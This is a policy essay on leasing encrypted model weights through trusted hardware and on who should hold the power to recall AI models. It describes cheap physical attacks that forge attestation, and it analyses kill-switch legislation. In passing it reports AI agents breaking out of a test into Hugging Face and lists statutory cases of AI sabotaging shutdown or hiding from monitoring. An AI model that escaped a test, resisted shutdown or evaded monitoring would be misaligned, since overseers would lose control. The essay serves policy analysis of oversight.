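If safeguards in the weights won't last, a developer can keep the weights encrypted and lease them to machines whose trusted hardware decrypts them only while the lease is current. Unlike a hospital, the ten would-be weapon makers in the earlier example have a reason to attack their own machines, and each could take one apart in private for as long as they liked.

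### Whom the hardware protects

Chip makers developed trusted hardware for servers with cloud computing in mind. A company that rents a machine in a data centre has to worry that the operator's staff will read its data. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that trusted hardware can keep the cloud provider from seeing what the customer computes. NVIDIA's version for GPUs, called confidential computing, has the same purpose, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

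Cloud operators seldom have a reason to take their own machines apart. They would lose customers if anyone found out, and guards and cameras make it hard for a single dishonest employee to do it. Chip makers therefore concentrated on defending against software attacks and left physical security to the operator.

With a lease, a remote developer's secret sits on a machine owned by the possible thief, who also owns the building. Ansari quotes a RAND report on the security features of NVIDIA's H100, which found that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Newer designs for attesting AI work often exclude physical attacks on the GPU too. *PAL*M* (2026), for instance, allows for an attacker who controls the host machine, but it assumes the NVIDIA chip is trustworthy and excludes attacks on the memory connection and GPU swaps.

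Attestation doesn't fill this gap, because it identifies the chip and the software but not who has the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of a company that builds on this technology, gives an example. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines. Anyone can run it on a suitable Intel machine in a basement, and the attestation report will look just like one from Google's data centre. A lease server that checked only the report would send the key to either machine.

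### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025 two groups of researchers published three physical attacks on trusted hardware. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for such attacks cost around $170,000. The Hacker News reported that the device for one, Battering RAM, cost $50. The other two, WireTap and TEE.fail, each needed less than $1,000 of equipment.

The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) matters most for leases, because it works on current servers and defeats attestation. The team reports extracting the keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports, even from machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With those keys, they could sign a report for a machine that had no protection. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, and ran AI software unprotected while appearing to meet every check. They say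 hobbyists could do the same with second-hand equipment, and that the results affect nearly all server-based trusted environments on the market.

A lease server that received a forged report of this kind would send the key to an unprotected machine. The machine's owner could then save the decrypted weights and keep using them after the lease expired.

Chuang and colleagues attacked blockchain services and a chatbot front end, not a developer's leased weights. Their forged reports came from the main processor next to the GPU, and they don't describe reading the GPU's own memory. A chip that decrypted the weights internally and never relied on the main processor might resist such attacks better. Naskar's Tessera, which is still only a design, would work this way. But the memory in the TEE.fail attack held encrypted data too, so someone would have to build Tessera and attack it to find out whether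 it is more secure.

| Attack | Access and equipment | What failed | Chip makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical, $50 | Protection of memory on Intel and AMD servers with older memory (DDR4) | Intel: out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical, under $1,000 | Attestation on Intel servers with older memory | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, under $1,000 | Attestation on current Intel servers; secrecy on current Intel and AMD servers | Both: out of scope |
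| Fabricked (2026) | Software only | Protection of memory and attestation on AMD servers | Fixes released or planned |
| TDXRay (2026) | Software only | Some secrecy on Intel servers | Protected software can guard against it |

The chip makers didn't dispute the physical attacks. Intel repeated in a short notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), that it doesn't promise to prevent attacks of this type. It had already declined to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap and Battering RAM. Intel advised anyone relying on a machine to understand how well its owner protects it physically. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations.

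Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that an update can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors. The encryption is weak because Intel adopted a simpler form, which always turns the same data into the same scrambled data, to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Servers already in use will therefore stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

AMD has sometimes fixed flaws it had not promised to fix. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that only somebody with physical access could exploit. AMD placed this flaw outside its threat model too, but could repair it with an update and released fixes in December 2025.

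Fabricked and TDXRay need no access to the hardware, so they threaten the cloud customers for whom chip makers developed these features. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked gives a malicious host full access to protected memory on AMD servers and lets it forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists updates that correct the underlying fault. According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), software can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance on hiding its memory patterns. A lease server could refuse machines without such updates, as long as their owners couldn't forge evidence of having them.

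### What 1,000 small risks add up to

Suppose a developer leases its weights to 1,000 hosts, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the decrypted weights, whether through a physical attack, a break-in or a dishonest employee. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A leaked copy has no lock, so it runs on any machine with enough memory, and its holder can post it online.

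| Number of hosts | Chance of a leak if each host's risk is 0.1% | Chance of a leak if each host's risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

A developer willing to accept a 5% chance of a leak could lease to 51 hosts if each had about a one in 1,000 risk of leaking. To lease to 1,000 hosts at the same overall risk, it would need each host's risk to be about one in 20,000.

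The mix of hosts matters as much as the number. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 hosts are hospitals and banks with a 0.01% risk each, and the other ten are the would-be weapon makers, who each have a 10% chance of defeating the hardware. The average risk is still about 0.1%, but the chance of a leak is 68%. Turning away those ten would reduce it to about 9%. In this example, vetting customers carefully would reduce the risk more than improving the hardware of the other 990.

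The risk also grows with time. If each host has a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, the chance that at least one of 1,000 hosts leaks within three years is 95%. Ending the leases early stops further risk but doesn't bring back a copy that has already leaked.

Real hosts aren't independent, which can make a leak either less or more likely than if they were. If the only danger were a flaw shared by all the machines, with a 0.1% chance of existing, either many hosts would leak or none would, so the chance of a leak would be close to 0.1%. But once somebody publishes a cheap method of attack, every hostile host becomes more dangerous on the same day.

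Chip licences are easier to enforce than a recall of leased weights. Petrie concedes that firmware licensing is open to physical attack, but argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Training a large model illegally requires unlocking thousands of chips, whereas someone who wants leased weights has to succeed only once, on one machine, and can then use ordinary hardware. A lock good enough to enforce a limit on training may therefore be too weak to protect a model. The forum post makes a similar comparison between operators running the same calculation, where one honest operator can expose a false result, and operators holding the same secret, which any one of them can reveal.

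### Choosing hosts by where the machine is

Developers could respond by leasing only to machines in places they trust. According to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain services that relied on trusted hardware have adopted similar restrictions since the attacks. Some check that a machine is in a recognised cloud data centre, and others send secrets only to processors on an approved list.

Intel has published a standard for such checks, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, though the forum post says the tools for it hadn't yet shipped. The operator of a data centre signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, and a remote party can match the statement to the processor's attestation report. Any hosting company could sign, not just the largest clouds, and a hospital might be able to sign for its own server room.

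The developer would then be trusting the hospital, and the hardware would add protection against its staff and burglars. This is reasonable for a hospital, but it doesn't help students or small businesses that the developer has never heard of, and they benefit most from being able to download a model without asking permission.

### What it costs, and who could use it

Trusted hardware needn't make a model much slower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same AI workloads with and without the hardware's protection on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. With careful configuration, protection reduced the rate of text generation by about 1–3%. With unadapted standard software, the reduction was 30–40%. Training on all eight chips slowed by 10–13%.

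With protection on, the chips calculate about as fast as before, and the delay comes from communication. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the main processor sends the GPU an instruction to start work. One test program sent about 181 such instructions for each step of text generation, and protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the researchers packed the whole step into a single instruction, protection made it only 4% longer. Traffic between chips is harder to speed up because the chips have to encrypt all of it, and this explains most of the slowdown in training.

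A hospital server that answers 1,000 questions an hour would thus answer about 970 to 990 with a good configuration, and perhaps 600 to 700 with a poor one. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, although they say NVIDIA reports similar results. They didn't test whether the protection works, or measure attestation, start-up or traffic between separate servers, which matter for leases and for the largest models.

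Their results do overtake one of Ansari's objections, that confidential computing on GPUs doesn't support work spread over several chips.

NVIDIA chips older than the H100 don't support confidential computing, and the server's main processor needs matching protection of its own. VentureBeat reports that 75% of organisations surveyed by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, and the research firm IDC said they were adopting confidential computing. That figure overstates how much hardware is ready, because it counts organisations, some of which may protect only a single database, rather than the share of AI chips that could run a leased model.

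Some closed models already run on customers' premises. In April 2025 Google announced that organisations would be able to run its Gemini models in their own data centres, on NVIDIA Blackwell machines with confidential computing. Buyers of such systems have contracts, known addresses and guarded server rooms, so they belong among the 990 hosts in the example above. The arrangement shows that a leading developer will put its weights in a building it doesn't control if it knows who the owner is, but it doesn't test whether the hardware can withstand a hostile owner.

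### Kill switches and distrust

Governments and chip makers argue mostly about controls on the chips themselves. In August 2025 NVIDIA's chief security officer wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. He argued that such controls would give attackers a single weakness to exploit, and compared them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption that officials could open. He also rejected the comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's user controls that feature.

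NVIDIA sells to buyers all over the world, so it has a commercial reason to say this. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for the Chinese market.

The objection about a single weakness applies less to Petrie's chips, which have no shutdown command for a thief to steal. They stop when nobody issues a new licence, so a thief with the regulator's signing key could keep forbidden chips running but couldn't use the key to switch off a hospital's chips. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, so that one stolen key isn't enough. An attacker could still stop the hospital's chips by knocking out the licensing service until their licences ran out.

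NVIDIA's point about consent is a good argument against a licence that a government imposes on a chip after its sale. It is a weaker argument against a model lease, because the user agrees to the lease before downloading the model, and NVIDIA already sells the hardware that a lease would need.

American lawmakers have concentrated on smuggling. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025 before the US Justice Department broke it up. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have location verification before export, and would require exporters to report diverted chips. A chip that reports its location can still run any model, so the bill wouldn't make models recallable. It might help a developer indirectly, by confirming that a leased machine was still in the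 approved data centre.

Location checks are among the more practical ideas in this field. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded message, and because no signal travels faster than light, the chip's response time limits how far away it can be. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. However, a chip in a permitted location may still be controlled by someone who shouldn't have it.

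Support for the power to disable chips remotely is harder to win. Ansari rates it as speculative on political grounds, separately from the engineering, because it would give a few chip-producing states, mainly the United States, power over everyone who imports chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters often take as a model, inspects nuclear sites with governments' consent and can't shut down a reactor remotely. Some proposals would require several governments to agree before chips could be disabled, but nobody has worked out a detailed design.

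Supporters reply that hardware controls could widen the market. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if a government could check what exported chips were doing, it might have less need to ban their sale to more countries. They add that the government would probably want to be extremely confident before relaxing existing bans, and would keep other defences.

### How far the hardware is from holding against states

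Ansari judges that the gap between today's commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state with physical access "remains substantial but is narrowing". Ansari thinks it is possible to build on commercial attestation in the near term, but that a version fit for governing AI still needs research.

The judgement depends on which of three kinds of attacker is involved. Companies that want to avoid fees or rules will mostly look for weaknesses in software, and existing techniques can deal with them. Well-funded groups outside government can attack some chips physically. States can take a chip apart in a specialised laboratory, but they can't do this to thousands of chips, and their more serious option is to plant a weakness during manufacturing. A state could also use legal pressure on a cloud company to get at a leased model, and the developer might never learn of it. According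 to the forum post, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which are secret orders that a cloud company can't reveal to its customers.

The evidence since 2025 supports half of Ansari's judgement. The gap in what the hardware can do has narrowed, since protection now covers eight chips working together with little loss of speed. The evidence on physical security is worse, because hobbyists, not just well-funded groups, can now afford the attacks. Protection for leased weights therefore falls short against other attackers as well as states.

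Ansari proposes a more modest standard than perfect protection, borrowed from nuclear inspections. An attack should cost more than obeying the rules, or at least leave traces that inspectors can find later. This suits a treaty on computing power, because a country that discovers cheating can respond, and the cheat has gained only some extra computing in the meantime. It works poorly for a model lease, because an inspector who finds a tampered chip six months later learns who leaked the weights but can't recall them.

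Proposed designs may do better. FlexHEG's sealed box, for example, would erase its secrets if anyone broke in. But Ansari notes that nobody has manufactured FlexHEG or Petrie's distributed off-switch, so neither has been tested against attack, and that early versions of FlexHEG may have to compromise on security. O'Gara and colleagues, who include several hardware security specialists, want protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, and list this as an unsolved problem.

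### Tests that would settle it

If 1,000 test hosts ran for a year without a leak, the yearly risk per host could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. Ruling out a risk above 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 hosts without a leak, so it makes more sense to measure what an attack costs than to count leaks.

A developer or government could give a leased machine holding decoy weights to a team of outside specialists and pay them if they extracted the weights. The team could do anything to the machine that a hostile buyer could. It would report the money, time and skill it had used, whether or not it succeeded. The tests should cover the whole chain, including the lease server, since TEE.fail succeeded by deceiving the remote party. They would also have to include several copies of the machine, to find out whether the second extraction is cheaper than the first.

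Outsiders also need to know how the hardware works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. If vendors published their designs, researchers could look for flaws before attackers found them. Ansari mentions proposals to build the security processor from open designs for the same reason.

A developer could then compare the cost of extracting the weights with the value of its model. If a team with $1,000 and a weekend can extract them, leasing to strangers amounts to open release after a delay, and the developer should apply the lower limits that Tse and colleagues propose for open weights. If well-equipped specialists fail after a year of trying, the developer could reasonably lease to many more hosts, and its recall would work on nearly all of them until someone published a better attack.

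## Is the power to recall worth its costs, and who should hold it?

Suppose the hardware passed those tests, and specialists spent a year attacking leased machines without extracting any weights. Developers could then recall a model from nearly everyone who held it, but people would still disagree about whether anyone should have that power. A recall may achieve little while similar models stay available, and whoever holds the power may misuse it.

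### Recalling one model among many

If a hospital's model recommends wrong drug doses because of a fault specific to that model, a recall ends the harm, and the hospital can switch to another model. If a model is recalled because it helps people break into computers, the attackers can switch too. Having many similar models available therefore makes it less disruptive to recall a faulty model, but it also gives less reason to recall a dangerously capable one.

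Open substitutes for the most capable closed models arrive months after them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines many tests into one score. In May 2026 it found that, on this score, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. It found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The table adds other estimates, including later ones from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

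| What the tests covered | Who measured it | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, earlier estimate | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Hacking, most of 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |

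The October figure is for GLM-5.3 and comes from different tests than AISI's, so it doesn't prove that the gap has widened again. All these numbers may be too low. According to *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The post also cautions that people who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions that make the models look worse. If the correction applied to Epoch AI's figure of four months, the true gap would be nearly eight months.

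Recalling a leading closed model keeps its abilities from attackers only until an open model catches up. If open models trail by *L* months and the host withdraws its model *m* months after release, attackers go without that level of ability for *L* − *m* months. With a four-month gap, withdrawing the model after one month gives three months of protection, and withdrawing it after five gives none. With a seven-month gap, the same withdrawals give six months and two. This assumes that no rival host offers the same ability with weaker safeguards.

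The value of those months depends on how quickly defenders can use them. AISI warned that the narrower gap gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack (The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*). Three months would help much more against software flaws than against a new biological virus.

Recalling an open model usually achieves less, because people may already have downloaded a substitute. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it well behind the leading US models at offensive hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block such work (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Even if Z.AI could have recalled every copy of GLM-5.2 after Kimi K3 came out, anyone who wanted it for hacking could have downloaded Kimi K3 instead.

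Agents can change models too. In USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains that an agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that connects the model to its tools and memory. A harness can be 20 to 30 lines of code and spread over several computers. If OpenAI cuts the connection, the harness can call Anthropic's model, then one hosted by Amazon, then a Chinese one. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the internet would be certain to stop such an agent.

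A safety measure can be useful without being certain to work, though. After a recall, an agent could switch to another supplier's model only if it had a working account there, and one that fell back from a leading closed model to an open one would be using a model several months behind. Even if the agent kept running, it might fail if its task was near the limit of what the better model could do.

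### Developers whom an order can't reach

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, says that "American law does not govern Chinese systems or global systems" (Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*). If Washington could recall every American model, everybody could still get as much help as the best Chinese open model provides. A smaller country has even less reach. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026), whose title quotation continues "created in the US", reports that the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026.

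An order can still reach companies that handle a foreign model at home, such as cloud hosts. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can work after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Like revoking a licence, an order to cloud hosts would mostly affect people who rely on a host.

Gomes worries about where users will go after a recall. He cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had banned. He thinks more users would stay within an auditor's reach if monitored cloud services were subsidised. A recall would probably drive fewer users out of that reach if it came with a replacement.

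### What users stand to lose

Customers of a hosted model can already lose access to it. Recall would extend that risk to people who now hold ordinary open weights, so its drawbacks would fall mainly on them.

The Fable 5 suspension gave other countries an idea of what it is like to lose a model on a foreign government's order. *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a Mondaq article for businesses, describes how the American order cut the UK off from the model without warning. It warns that a foreign government's power to do this by sending a letter could threaten national security and the economy, and argues that the danger is greatest in AI because most suppliers are American.

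Suppliers have their own reasons for cutting off customers. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed doing so on 12 November. Cursor makes a popular program for writing code with AI. SpaceX, its new owner, also develops the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's.

OpenAI used the same power here as in a recall, although this was not one, since the models kept running for its other customers. It made the decision because of who owned Cursor. A company may have fair reasons for not wanting to supply a rival, and Cursor got 76 days' notice, while Fable's users got none. But people who had built their work around OpenAI's models in Cursor had done nothing to cause the decision. A month earlier, OpenAI had signed the industry letter that lists avoiding lock-in to one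 provider as a benefit of open weights.

If Cursor had been running an open-weight model, OpenAI could not have taken it away. Under a lease, OpenAI could have refused to renew Cursor's permission while renewing everyone else's, and the hardware would have enforced the refusal. The conditions Gagnon and colleagues attach to their M-licences would rule this out by requiring the developer to treat all users in the same situation alike. A lease could include the same promise, and a hospital deciding whether to rely on leased weights would want it in writing, along with a minimum notice period except in emergencies.

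Critics also expect governments to use the power for other ends. Thierer calls a mandatory switch over any information or communications system "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", and sees free-speech problems with heavy-handed content regulation. Supporters of an emergency "internet kill switch" in 2010 gave up partly because others feared that central control could threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

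### Leaving the power with the developer

The developer usually learns of a fault first and can act fastest. OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update within days without consulting any authority. The risk of losing customers also discourages a developer from switching a model off without good reason.

A developer's financial incentive makes it slow to withdraw a profitable model when the harm falls on people who aren't its customers. It may also use its power to recall models against rivals. American law doesn't currently require developers of the most powerful models to keep a working way to stop them, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Leaving the decision to developers therefore depends on each of them having kept that ability and choosing to use it.

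### Giving it to a government

The AI Kill Switch Act is the most developed American attempt to change this. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. By 26 November it was still in committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the year's session ended (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that operate a system trained with more than $100 million of computing power, offer it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it the year before. They would have to be able to stop the model, cut off users and shut the system down.

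The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take such steps after deciding that a "covered incident" had happened. These incidents include:

- a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down;
- a system hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage;
- a system pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

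The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company carries out the order itself and the government gets no switch of its own. The order must be proportionate, so officials could begin by having the company slow the system down or suspend some accounts. The company must also preserve the weights so that a shutdown can be reversed.

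A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force during the review. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, that counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, so a company that only just met the revenue test could lose a year's income from the system in 25 days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

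**Downloaded weights** are mostly outside the bill. It doesn't cover a developer that only posts files for download, because that developer doesn't offer a hosted service. Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, because once a company has released them, "people just take them" and change what they want (the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). He left open whether they might join an alert system later.

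The wording is a little wider than that. It applies to whoever operates a system, so a cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting one large open model might be covered for its own service. The Secretary would also have to update the definitions every year, taking into account how developers make their weights available. If a later rule covered publishers of ordinary weights, they couldn't comply, because they can't stop copies that others have downloaded. The rule would amount to a ban on publishing unless they could lease the weights instead.

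### Reasons for and against the Act

Moran wants to make sure "humans keep the capability to control the technology we build". Lieu compares the bill to crash testing for cars and says it wouldn't slow model development. Mark Beall, who leads the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, expects customers to trust developers who can stop their agents, and so to use those agents for more important work. The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. The poll result doesn't show whom those voters would trust with that ability.

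The sponsors say the bill addresses the problems behind two incidents of 2026, the Fable 5 suspension and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but it fits both cases poorly. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast points out. Lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion still applied once the agents had left the test environment. In the Fable case, the government acted on a report that researchers had found prompts that got past the safeguards. Nobody had reported deaths, sabotage or a system pursuing its own goals, so the bill would probably not have authorised that order. It also would not stop the Commerce Department from using export law again.

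Reason's article also reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, but the draft is from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in (Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026)).

Thierer's better objection is that companies may do only what the government requires, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. Others object to who would hold the power. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. Nguyen and a fellow lawyer, Derek Bambauer, reject the premise. In the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), they describe a rogue AI that locks out its operators while it attacks air traffic control, and argue that such science fiction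 makes bad policy.

States may act on their own. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill requiring kill switches, but about two years later, in September 2026, he ordered an expert panel to study a kill switch (The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026)).

### Splitting the power

A third arrangement requires several parties to agree. Suppose each of three holders has a 10% chance of wanting to stop a model that should keep running, and a 10% chance of refusing to stop one that should be stopped. If their mistakes are independent, the voting rule greatly affects how often the group makes each mistake.

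| Who must agree | Chance of a needless recall | Chance of missing a needed one |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

A two-of-three rule reduces both errors. If each holder errs 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least two err together only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). The benefit disappears if the holders make the same mistakes. Adding the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence as voters would achieve little, because both serve the same president as the Secretary of Homeland Security. A developer, a regulator and a court would be more independent of one another.

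Voting may take too long in a fast-moving incident. One solution is to let any single holder order a stop for, say, three days, after which the model comes back unless a second holder agrees to extend it. Users would then lose access for three days if the order was needless. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, an order continues until the Secretary or a court lifts it.

Gomes wants a multilateral body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. This would answer the British complaint about foreign letters, since no single country could cut off the others. But if the United States and China each insisted on a veto, the results would resemble those in the "all three" row, where needless recalls are rare and needed ones often fail.

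Whoever decides to shut down a model also has to find someone able to do it. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, point out that the system's developer may not have technical control over a shutdown. A shutdown could mean blocking one network address, disconnecting one chip or cutting power to a whole data centre, and different people often control each of these. *AI Kill Switches* advises whoever gives the order to find out where the incident is coming from, how to stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that method. Without that information, even an official with undisputed authority might shut down the wrong thing, or far too much. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that it remains unclear who would use the switches lawmakers want,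 what they would shut off and when.

### Disagreements about facts

The considerations so far fit into one comparison. Let *q* be the yearly chance that somebody needs to recall a model, *H* the harm it would do if left alone, and *s* the share of that harm that would happen anyway through other models. Let *r* be the yearly chance of a needless or abusive recall, and *C* what that would cost. The power is worth having if

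*q*(1 − *s*)*H* > *rC*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *q* is 1%, *H* is 1,000, *r* is 5% and *C* is 20. The right-hand side is then 1. If other models would cause 90% of the harm anyway, the left-hand side is also 1, and the power brings no net benefit. If only one model has the fault, so that *s* is zero, the left-hand side is 10.

Supporters and critics of recall mostly disagree about the facts, namely the values of *s* and *r*. Estimating *s* requires observing what attackers do after a recall, and the 18-day Fable suspension was a chance to do so. Anthropic showed that other models could find the same flaws, but not that attackers switched to those models. Hosts of rival models could check whether suspicious activity rose in those weeks. If most attackers switched within a day, supporters would have to accept that recalling one model does little against misuse. If most gave up,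 or did noticeably worse with the substitutes, critics would have to concede that a few months' lead is worth something.

Estimating *r* requires a record of every recall and cut-off, including the reason given and whether the danger turned out to be real. The Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress on each order, but it would exempt the company's nonpublic information from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders might struggle to judge whether the danger was real. A decade of orders that all concerned real faults ought to reassure Thierer, but even one order against a company that had annoyed the president would strongly support his case.

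Hospitals and other users could measure *C* by rehearsing suddenly losing the model and timing the switch to a fallback. The bill's drafters seem to have anticipated the need for fallbacks, since the Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

### Disagreements about values

Better measurements won't settle how to weigh *H* against *C*, because people who accept the same estimates could still vote differently. Someone who thinks that even a tiny chance of mass death outweighs any commercial loss will put up with many needless recalls. Someone else may regard a wrongful shutdown of a country's public services as a grave harm in itself, even if the services are back the next day.

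People also disagree about whom to trust with the power to recall models, and every possible holder has failed somebody. An American who distrusts the administration may prefer to leave the power with companies, while a coder who relied on Cursor may prefer the administration. Staff at a British hospital cannot vote in the country that could switch off their model, and might reasonably object to that however carefully Washington used the power.

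Some people choose open weights specifically to be independent, and a lease requires them to get permission every week. Evidence that lease holders behave well would make a lease less risky for them, but they would still need permission.
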